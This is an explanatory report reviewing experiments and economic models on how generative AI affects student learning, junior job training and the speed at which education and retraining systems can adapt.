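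In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only ordinary materials such as the textbook. All three then took an exam without AI.

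| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | +127% | No detectable difference |

Bastani and colleagues say pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The hint-giving version largely prevented the harm, but its users, who had more than doubled their practice scores, did no better in the exam than pupils who had worked from a textbook. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine from some of the researchers' own university, adds that this version also included input from teachers, so the hints may not explain the whole difference between the two chatbots.

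In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 employed, mostly junior software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, a library that none of them knew. About half an hour later, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, and those who had not averaged 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter fewer marks, though Anthropic's summary of the study calls it "17% lower". The AI group finished the programs only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

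The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI made more mistakes during the task and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognize errors. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
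| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Began alone, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The pattern is striking, but the groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own way of working.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping is a rough measure of giving up.

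| Trial | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is too large because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since people who could not do fractions could still pass using the assistant's correct answers. In the second trial, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

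Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards. Payment did not depend on correct answers. Some of the skipping may have come from annoyance at losing a helpful tool in a task that did not matter. A student preparing for an exam might not react the same way.

### An experiment in which people learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. Students could use AI in half the computer rooms, chosen at random. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

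Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), though that estimate is less certain. They also wrote somewhat better essays unaided.

Some students broke the rules on the first test, and more of them were in the AI group. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations. No one broke the rules in the second session, so cheating on the test cannot explain the later gain.

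Both groups studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes explain the result with a model in which AI has two uses. As a tutor, it makes each minute of reading more productive, so students learn more. As a ghostwriter, it lets students produce a good essay without their own effort, so they learn less. At Middlebury, most students used it at least partly as a tutor, and the tutoring effect was stronger on average.

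### What separates harm from benefit

The results of the four experiments are consistent if how much people learn depends on whether they or the AI do the thinking. At Middlebury, 61 per cent of the students who used AI used it only to help with their own work, mainly by asking for explanations. They scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the no-AI group on the first test and 0.24 higher a week later. Another 9 per cent had the AI do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. In the second fractions trial, people who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints.

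People in these comparisons chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or explanations, and more able or more interested people may have chosen explanations. Bastani and colleagues randomized only the type of chatbot, and the other three teams randomized only access to AI. In the fractions trial, 37 people had access to AI but said they did not use it, so they practised in much the same way as people who never had access. They still solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for people without access. Most of that 12-point gap presumably comes from differences between the people in the two groups, and a similar bias could account for the whole 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

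Better evidence comes from experiments that steer people towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial. In four, steering people to do more of the thinking themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. In one of those, written advice led students to paste questions into the AI less often, but their exam scores did not improve.

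Leaving everything to the learner does not work well either. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which 329 students received AI feedback containing instructions on what to change, prompts to reflect, or both. Many novices did nothing with the reflective prompts. Students who got both revised their work most often.

Time probably also matters. The Middlebury experiment kept study time nearly equal, whereas a student at home can finish early and stop. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary pupils, which found that AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as non-users scored just as well. Motivation may explain some of the remaining difference. The Middlebury students knew a test was coming and could win money for correct answers, while Shen and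 Tamkin told their engineers to expect a quiz but also to work as fast as they could. This is a guess, because none of the four experiments varied the stakes.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The gain from ordinary use is probably smaller, because many of the studies tested specially designed tutors. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 per cent were large enough to meet minimum statistical standards, and another review that found signs that disappointing results go unpublished. The evidence is good enough to reject the claims that AI always harms learning and that a student who produces a better essay has necessarily learned more.

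### Plenty of data on use, little on learning

The experiments cover at most about a thousand people each, for minutes or weeks. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these do not show what the users could do afterwards without AI. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap" because the records mostly describe skilled people using expertise they already have (the stock) and give little evidence of whether beginners are acquiring any (its formation).

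Fan's earlier essay argued that AI undermines education as a means of recovery. Fan now makes the narrower claim that nobody has shown AI to be eroding skill across a population and that existing data could not settle the question, which is much easier to defend. About one in eight conversations on a major AI platform concerns coursework, and in nearly half of students' conversations with Claude, the student gave an instruction and took the result. Students who do that may be avoiding the work or checking an answer they have already worked out.

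Surveys have the same limitation. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that 82.7 per cent of Middlebury students used AI during the autumn 2024 semester. Of those users, 85.1 per cent used it to explain concepts and 79.1 per cent to summarize texts. Most students thought it improved their understanding, but such impressions are unreliable. In the experiment, students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, when the real gain was 3.9. People also under-reported less flattering uses. Of those allowed AI, 17 per cent said they had used it to draft text, but chat records showed that 29 per cent had.

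Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform that records both practice and test results to compare mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it cannot. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the problems AI could easily solve. They did worse on these problems in later supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones, where the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent relative to the other problems. An increase of that size would take a student from 60 per cent correct to about 74 per cent.

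A general decline in students' ability would have lowered both sets of scores, so cheating with AI is by far the best explanation for the split. A school that relies on unsupervised tests could therefore mistake a loss of skill for an improvement. The data do not record which students used AI, so they cannot show how much learning each of them lost.

National wage statistics would also be slow to reveal a problem. If AI left every new graduate 10 per cent less skilled, graduates' average skill would be about 2.5 per cent lower after ten years, because the affected people would make up about a quarter of working graduates. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 24 per cent a decade between 1979 and 2017, and growth at that rate would easily hide such a loss.

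Fan proposes linking students' chat records, with their consent, to unaided tests taken before the course, just after it and later. Other students would be randomly assigned to get answers, hints or feedback. Such a study would need thousands of participants to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. AI companies already offer learning modes meant to make students think, but as of mid-2026 Fan had found no published evaluation of whether any of them improves learning.

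### First jobs as training

Senior lawyers and engineers learned much of what they know in years of junior work. The fall in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI could therefore reduce the number of experienced people later, even if schools and colleges teach as well as ever.

A simple example with invented yearly figures shows how the training can disappear. Suppose a career has two stages of equal length. In the first, a junior at a law firm does routine work worth $50,000, but teaching the junior takes up $20,000 of a senior lawyer's time, so the firm can pay $30,000. In the second, the trained lawyer earns $100,000. Other jobs pay $40,000 in both stages, so the junior accepts $10,000 a year less at first and earns $60,000 a year more later.

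If AI can do the same routine work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth no more than that. After covering the cost of teaching, the firm has nothing left to pay the junior. The career as a whole still pays better than the alternative ($100,000 against $80,000 over the two stages), but few people can live without pay while they train. So the firm uses AI for the routine work, and no lawyer is trained for the second stage.

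Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy in which novices do routine work for experts and learn by watching them. Novices have no savings, so they can pay for this training only by accepting lower wages, and wages cannot fall below a certain level. In the model, firms therefore automate more junior work than is best for society. This gives today's experts cheaper help but deprives later generations of the knowledge that novices would have picked up.

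Ide estimates the loss in yearly growth of output per person, in percentage points, as

loss = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − ax^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth (0.02), a is the share of junior tasks that AI takes over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (0.65). θ describes how widely experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years). If AI takes over 5 per cent of junior tasks, annual growth falls by 0.05 percentage points. If it takes over 30 per cent, annual growth falls by 0.35 percentage points, and by 2100 output is 14 per cent lower than without AI, even after a one-off productivity gain of 7 per cent.

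Ide calls these rough calculations, not forecasts. They depend heavily on the share of growth that comes from tacit knowledge, which nobody can measure well. If that share were 30 per cent instead of 65, the larger loss would shrink from 0.35 points to 0.07. Ide also assumes that every automated task would have taught the novice something, and leaves out any help AI gives to innovation.

### When firms would pay for training anyway

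The law firm could pay its junior a living wage of $25,000 and recover the money later by paying the trained lawyer $75,000 instead of $100,000. But a rival could then hire the lawyer away for $100,000, and the first firm would not recover its money. Firms are more willing to pay for training if the skill is useful mainly to them, if they have few rivals, or if the junior can credibly promise to stay or repay the cost. American workers in office jobs exposed to AI have changed employers less often since ChatGPT appeared, which may make training less risky for firms.

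Training can also survive because AI makes experts more valuable. In the traditional bargain, a master teaches an apprentice and pays them less than they produce (Luis Rayo, quoted in Kellogg Insight, 2026). In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo examine when this bargain survives by comparing the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as the novice, the career is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the career collapse.

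For example, if an expert produces $300,000 a year and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces $100,000, the ratio is 3 and the career is safe. If better AI raises the novice's figure to $150,000 without helping the expert, the ratio falls to 2. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has tested it on real careers. Still, the model suggests that training is safer in fields where experts have a wider lead over AI.

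Better loans for trainees would not necessarily solve the problem. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, assume that people can borrow freely and that markets work perfectly, and still find that automating junior tasks can reduce output in the long run. In their model, cheap automation lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. If senior work accounts for a share α of output, and automation costs w per unit of junior work, juniors earn w and seniors earn

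α × [(1 − α)/w]^((1 − α)/α)

The table uses this formula with α = 0.6 and a unit of $100,000. Future pay counts half as much as present pay, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 3.5 per cent a year over twenty years.

| Cost of automating junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career to someone starting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worthwhile | $40,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
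| $20,000 | $20,000 | $95,000 | $68,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $151,000 | $86,000 |

In the second row, total pay over the career rises, but so much of it comes late that the career is worth less to a beginner. Some people choose other work, so the supply of experienced workers falls. In the third row, automation is so productive that the career becomes more attractive than before. In this model, the supply of experienced workers is at risk when AI is only slightly cheaper than a junior.

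Asriyan and colleagues tested the idea on earlier robots and software in the United States. Industries where these mainly took over young workers' jobs later lost more employment than those where they mainly took over older workers'. That fits the model, but the data do not show that fewer people became skilled.

### New tasks to learn from

Junior work need not disappear if AI also creates more of it. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) assume that workers learn at a rate proportional to the number of tasks people still do. AI removes some of these tasks but also helps managers think of new products and services, which create new tasks. If AI takes over 20 of an occupation's 100 tasks and managers add 30, workers have 110 tasks to learn from. If AI takes over 60 instead, they have 70.

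When firms automate, they ignore the effect on learning because trained workers can take their skills to other firms in the industry. They therefore automate too much and create too few new tasks. The economy can end up in either of two lasting states. In one, experienced managers keep creating work for beginners, who become experienced managers. In the other, there are few beginners and eventually few people who could create work for them.

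The April version of the paper stresses this trap. In slides from summer 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues report that learning increases while AI is moderately productive but collapses when AI becomes very productive. They add that even an ideal planner would then stop training people, because machines could do the work so cheaply. This may be efficient in the model, but it would stop workers from moving up to harder work.

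### Whether AI could shorten training

AI might also replace some of the teaching that makes juniors expensive. In the law firm, an AI tutor that did three-quarters of the teaching would reduce the firm's teaching costs from $20,000 to $5,000, so the firm could pay the junior $15,000 instead of nothing. If the tutor also halved the length of training, the junior would live on low pay for half as long.

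There is some evidence that AI can teach skills that people normally learn through practice. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 adults practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and gave advice. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, far more than in most education experiments. Participants did the practice themselves, unlike people who ask a chatbot for an answer.

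Results from professional work are less encouraging for beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by David Autor and others in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Experienced lawyers may learn more from a draft because they can tell what is good about it. If so, AI would help experts improve more than it would help beginners become experts. No experiment has followed beginners for the years it takes to become an expert.

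Ide also considers the case where experts can consult an AI "co-pilot" that supplies some of the knowledge they didn't acquire when young. This would partly make up for lost training. But if people can do reasonably well later without having learned much, they have less reason to accept low pay early in their careers in order to learn.

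## How fast schools, students and training systems can change

Even if difficult work remains for people and schools can teach it, education may respond too slowly. Dial telephones took more than twenty years to spread across the United States, long enough for a girl to start school, finish it and choose typing instead of the switchboard. If AI spreads much faster, machines may take over work while people are still training for it.

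### A timeline

The table shows when the first newly trained workers would be ready if each kind of preparation began in autumn 2026. The two years allowed for creating a new degree are an assumption.

| Preparation | Time needed | Workers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Typical retraining course in American trials | About 6 months | Spring 2027 |
| Existing bachelor's degree | 4 years | 2030 |
| New bachelor's degree | 2 years to set up, 4 to teach | 2032 |
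| School and college for a child of five | 17 years | 2043 |

National reforms add further delay, such as the 17 years that Norway took to extend compulsory schooling.

The best AI agent's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, about a quarter of the time it takes to earn a bachelor's degree. AI's abilities can therefore change a great deal between a student's enrolment and graduation, although a higher score does not mean that firms have handed over the work.

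If employers stopped paying for a skill in autumn 2034, someone who takes a six-month course now could use it at work for about seven and a half years. A student starting an existing degree now could use it for about four years, and the first graduates of a new degree for about two. A child starting school now could never use it at work. Fast change therefore favours short courses for specific skills and gives schools a reason to teach children things that will be useful whatever jobs exist in 2043.

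### How students have responded

American students are moving out of computing and into health care. The table shows year-on-year changes in enrolment from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

| Programme | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, four-year colleges | −8.4% | −12.4% |
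| Computing, two-year colleges | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Health, four-year colleges | +6.0% to +7.1% | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +6.0% to +7.1% | +4.3% |

The autumn figures may change because only about 46 per cent of institutions had reported, according to Palmer and Knott's *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, so students are mostly changing subject rather than giving up on college.

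New students have probably moved faster than these totals suggest. Each year's class makes up about a quarter of a four-year programme, so if nobody switches subject midway, a 12 per cent fall in the total means the entering class was smaller than the departing one by about half a normal class. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computing majors in their final year and 34 in the year below.

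AI is not the only possible reason for the fall in computing enrolment. Technology firms had been laying people off, and some students may have switched to data science, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *changing landscape of postsecondary education*. Graduate computing enrolment also fell, by 10.4 per cent, but new limits on graduate student loans, which took effect this year, and a drop in international graduate enrolment in the spring may have contributed.

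There is some evidence of a move towards the skilled trades, but students are not abandoning degrees for trades in large numbers. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Trade schools see enrollment bumps as students worry about AI, job security* (2026) reports growth at trade schools, and enrolment in undergraduate certificate programmes rose by 10.2 per cent in spring 2026. But enrolment grew by only 2.8 per cent at public two-year colleges that focus on vocational courses, compared with 5.5 per cent at those that prepare students to transfer to a four-year college.

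More people could probably find work in the trades. The data company Lightcast estimates there are three openings for every person who completes training in a skilled trade, according to ACTE's *New Report Finds Nationwide Shortage of Workers in Skilled Trades* (2026). The ratio may exaggerate the shortage, because many people learn a trade on the job without completing a programme.

### Gluts and shortages

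Students choose a subject using what they know about jobs at the time, but enter the labour market years later. At the University of Tennessee, computing enrolment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 the next year. It was still growing two years after hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI began to weaken. Colleges can also misjudge future demand, and on a larger scale, as MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes, and they cannot easily retrain computing lecturers to teach nursing. Marcus's *As some colleges strain for students, others with hot majors are bursting* (2026) reports that some colleges with majors that lead to well-paid jobs are already "bursting at the seams".

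The same delay could now produce a shortage of computing graduates around 2030, unless AI reduces demand for them at least as fast as their number falls. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found that, among graduates entering highly exposed occupations, those who had taken more AI-exposed coursework found jobs sooner and started on higher pay. This is one reason not to abandon computing, though the finding is only a correlation, and stronger students may have chosen those courses.

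Following employers' current demand is also risky. Luckhurst (2026), in *Students’ Subject Choices ‘Not Matching Up to Workforce Needs’*, reports an analysis of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia that found too few students in business and engineering and too many in IT and biology. But much business work is office work that is highly exposed to AI, so today's shortage of business graduates may end before a new student graduates.

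### Course content that falls behind

Colleges can also keep a subject and change what they teach in it. The economists Barbara Biasi and Song Ma measured how up to date American courses were by comparing the text of about 1.7 million syllabuses with older and newer academic articles. They found large differences between courses. Selective and well-funded colleges taught more recent knowledge, as did lecturers active in research. The syllabuses predate ChatGPT, and recent research is not always what employers need. But the results suggest students at poorer colleges would wait longest for new material.

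In *The Capability Ladder*, Memari and Rudolph (2026) argue that computing departments can fall behind by ignoring AI or waste effort by rebuilding courses around each new tool. They recommend changing assignments within existing courses, which is quicker than creating a new degree. For example, students in an introductory programming course could use AI for a first draft but would have to explain two of its errors, write their own tests and fix faulty code live. Memari and Rudolph have tried their general approach in only one course, over two semesters, so there is little evidence yet that it works.

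### Teaching more of the wrong skill

A school can respond quickly to AI and still make things worse if it considers only how AI changes teaching. Suppose it divides ten hours a week between coding and negotiation, which pay equally well, and each skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. Five hours each is best. AI then makes coding lessons 50 per cent more effective but halves the pay for coding. If the school notices only the better lessons, it chooses the hours of coding, t, that maximize

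1.5√t + √(10 − t)

and raises coding to 6.9 hours. If it also considers the lower pay, it maximizes

0.5 × 1.5√t + √(10 − t)

and cuts coding to 3.6 hours. Its pupils then earn about 6 per cent more than they would with the 6.9-hour timetable. The gap between the two timetables widens as AI gets better at both teaching and doing the work.

The argument depends on AI being best at teaching the skills it is most likely to take over. This is plausible for skills with checkable answers, because AI can practise them during training and mark pupils' attempts. In a small pilot survey, 20 people tended to rate AI as most useful for teaching skills that scored high on an index of vulnerability to automation. A language model produced the index, so the result reflects expectations rather than real changes in pay.

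Schools could also go wrong by cutting a vulnerable subject altogether. If basic coding helps people use and check AI, and expert coders remain scarce, only intermediate coding skills lose their value. The best choice may then be to teach most pupils the basics and train a few to expert level.

### A queue for retraining

Students can wait a year before choosing a subject, but displaced workers need an income. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models what happens when many of them need retraining at once. AI eventually takes over a fixed number of jobs, N, and the number of people displaced each year is

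N × κ × a(1 − a)

where a is the share of those jobs that AI has already taken and κ is the speed of adoption. Displacement peaks at Nκ/4 a year, when AI has taken half the jobs.

If AI eventually displaces 20 million workers, a speed of 0.15 means that job losses peak at 750,000 a year and take about 29 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the total. At a speed of 0.60, they peak at 3 million a year, and the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about seven years. The main American retraining programme for adults issues about 200,000 vouchers a year.

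People in the queue either retrain, at a yearly rate ρ, or give up work permanently, at a yearly rate μ. If both rates are constant, the share who eventually retrain is

ρ / (ρ + μ)

If displaced workers retrain at a rate (ρ) of 0.20 and leave the workforce permanently at a rate (μ) of 0.05, 80 per cent of them retrain. If μ rises to 0.20, only half do. In the model, μ rises when the queue for retraining gets crowded and when retrained workers push down pay in the remaining jobs. Faster adoption of AI therefore leaves more people permanently out of work, even though AI takes the same number of jobs in the end.

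In Levy Yeyati's numerical example, 91.5 per cent of the working-age population is eventually employed after slow adoption and 83.5 per cent after fast adoption. Pay in the remaining jobs eventually falls by about 20 per cent in the slow case and 15 per cent in the fast one. Fewer people compete for those jobs after fast adoption, so the fast transition looks better if judged only by wages.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that crowding makes people give up. If μ stayed constant, speed would not affect how many people left work for good. Levy Yeyati cites research that gives the assumption some support. In American areas exposed to Chinese imports, losses lasted more than a decade and many people stopped looking for work. But the model leaves out retirement and young people entering the workforce, although about half of a real workforce turns over in 25 years. It also leaves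 out productivity gains in the remaining jobs, and Levy Yeyati accepts that this omission makes the case for intervention look stronger. In an extended version of the model, new tasks absorb some displaced workers and fewer give up.

Age makes the problem worse. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) assumes that older people complete retraining at 60 per cent of the rate of younger ones and give up more often. If younger people retrain at a rate of 0.20 and give up at a rate of 0.02, 91 per cent of them eventually retrain. If the rates for older people are 0.12 and 0.05, 71 per cent of them do. So even if AI first reduces hiring of the young, older workers could make up most of those who never return to work.

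Both papers imply that a country with more training capacity can adopt AI faster without driving more people out of work. Capacity helps most if it exists before displacement peaks. Firms can also retrain staff before dismissing them, which keeps them out of the queue for public training. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey experiment with German tax advisory firms, found that employers who received information about automation planned more training for their staff, though they may not have provided it.

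### Current policy in the United States and Singapore

American policy is moving towards shorter courses. Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, used to exclude courses shorter than 15 weeks. A law signed in July 2025 extended them, from July 2026, to job training that lasts between 8 and 15 weeks. State governors must approve each course, which must already have run for at least a year. At least 70 per cent of its students must finish, and 70 per cent of those who finish must find a job. These rules should exclude some bad courses, which is reasonable given how little the average American retraining course has achieved, but they delay funding for courses in new skills.

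Singapore gives adults more time to retrain. In 2024 its SkillsFuture programme gave citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 in credit for selected courses. Those who take certain full-time courses can also receive up to S$3,000 a month for up to two years, depending on their previous earnings. This allowance helps replace lost wages, which American vouchers mostly do not cover.

### Reasons to expect more time

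Firms may adopt AI much more slowly than it improves. Levy Yeyati cites research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn showing that many major technologies took decades to spread, and in late 2026 people still used AI for far fewer tasks than it could speed up. But a technology can spread slowly across a country and still arrive suddenly in a workplace, as the assembly line did at Ford in 1913–14. Colleges then have time to adapt, but a particular worker may get no warning.

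General education may also keep its value when specific skills do not, because it helps people learn new skills faster. But it includes writing and analysis, which AI now does well, and finishing high school did not protect older telephone operators. General education probably helps people most when they are able to spend time on further training.

AI could shorten that training, since good AI tutors have raised test scores in several experiments. If a tutor halved the time a four-year degree takes, a student starting in autumn 2026 could graduate in 2028 instead of 2030. Practice with patients or machinery would be harder to speed up, as would courses whose funding depends on hours of teaching. The new Pell rules require at least 150 hours over at least eight weeks, so a course that used AI to teach the same skill in 100 hours would not qualify.
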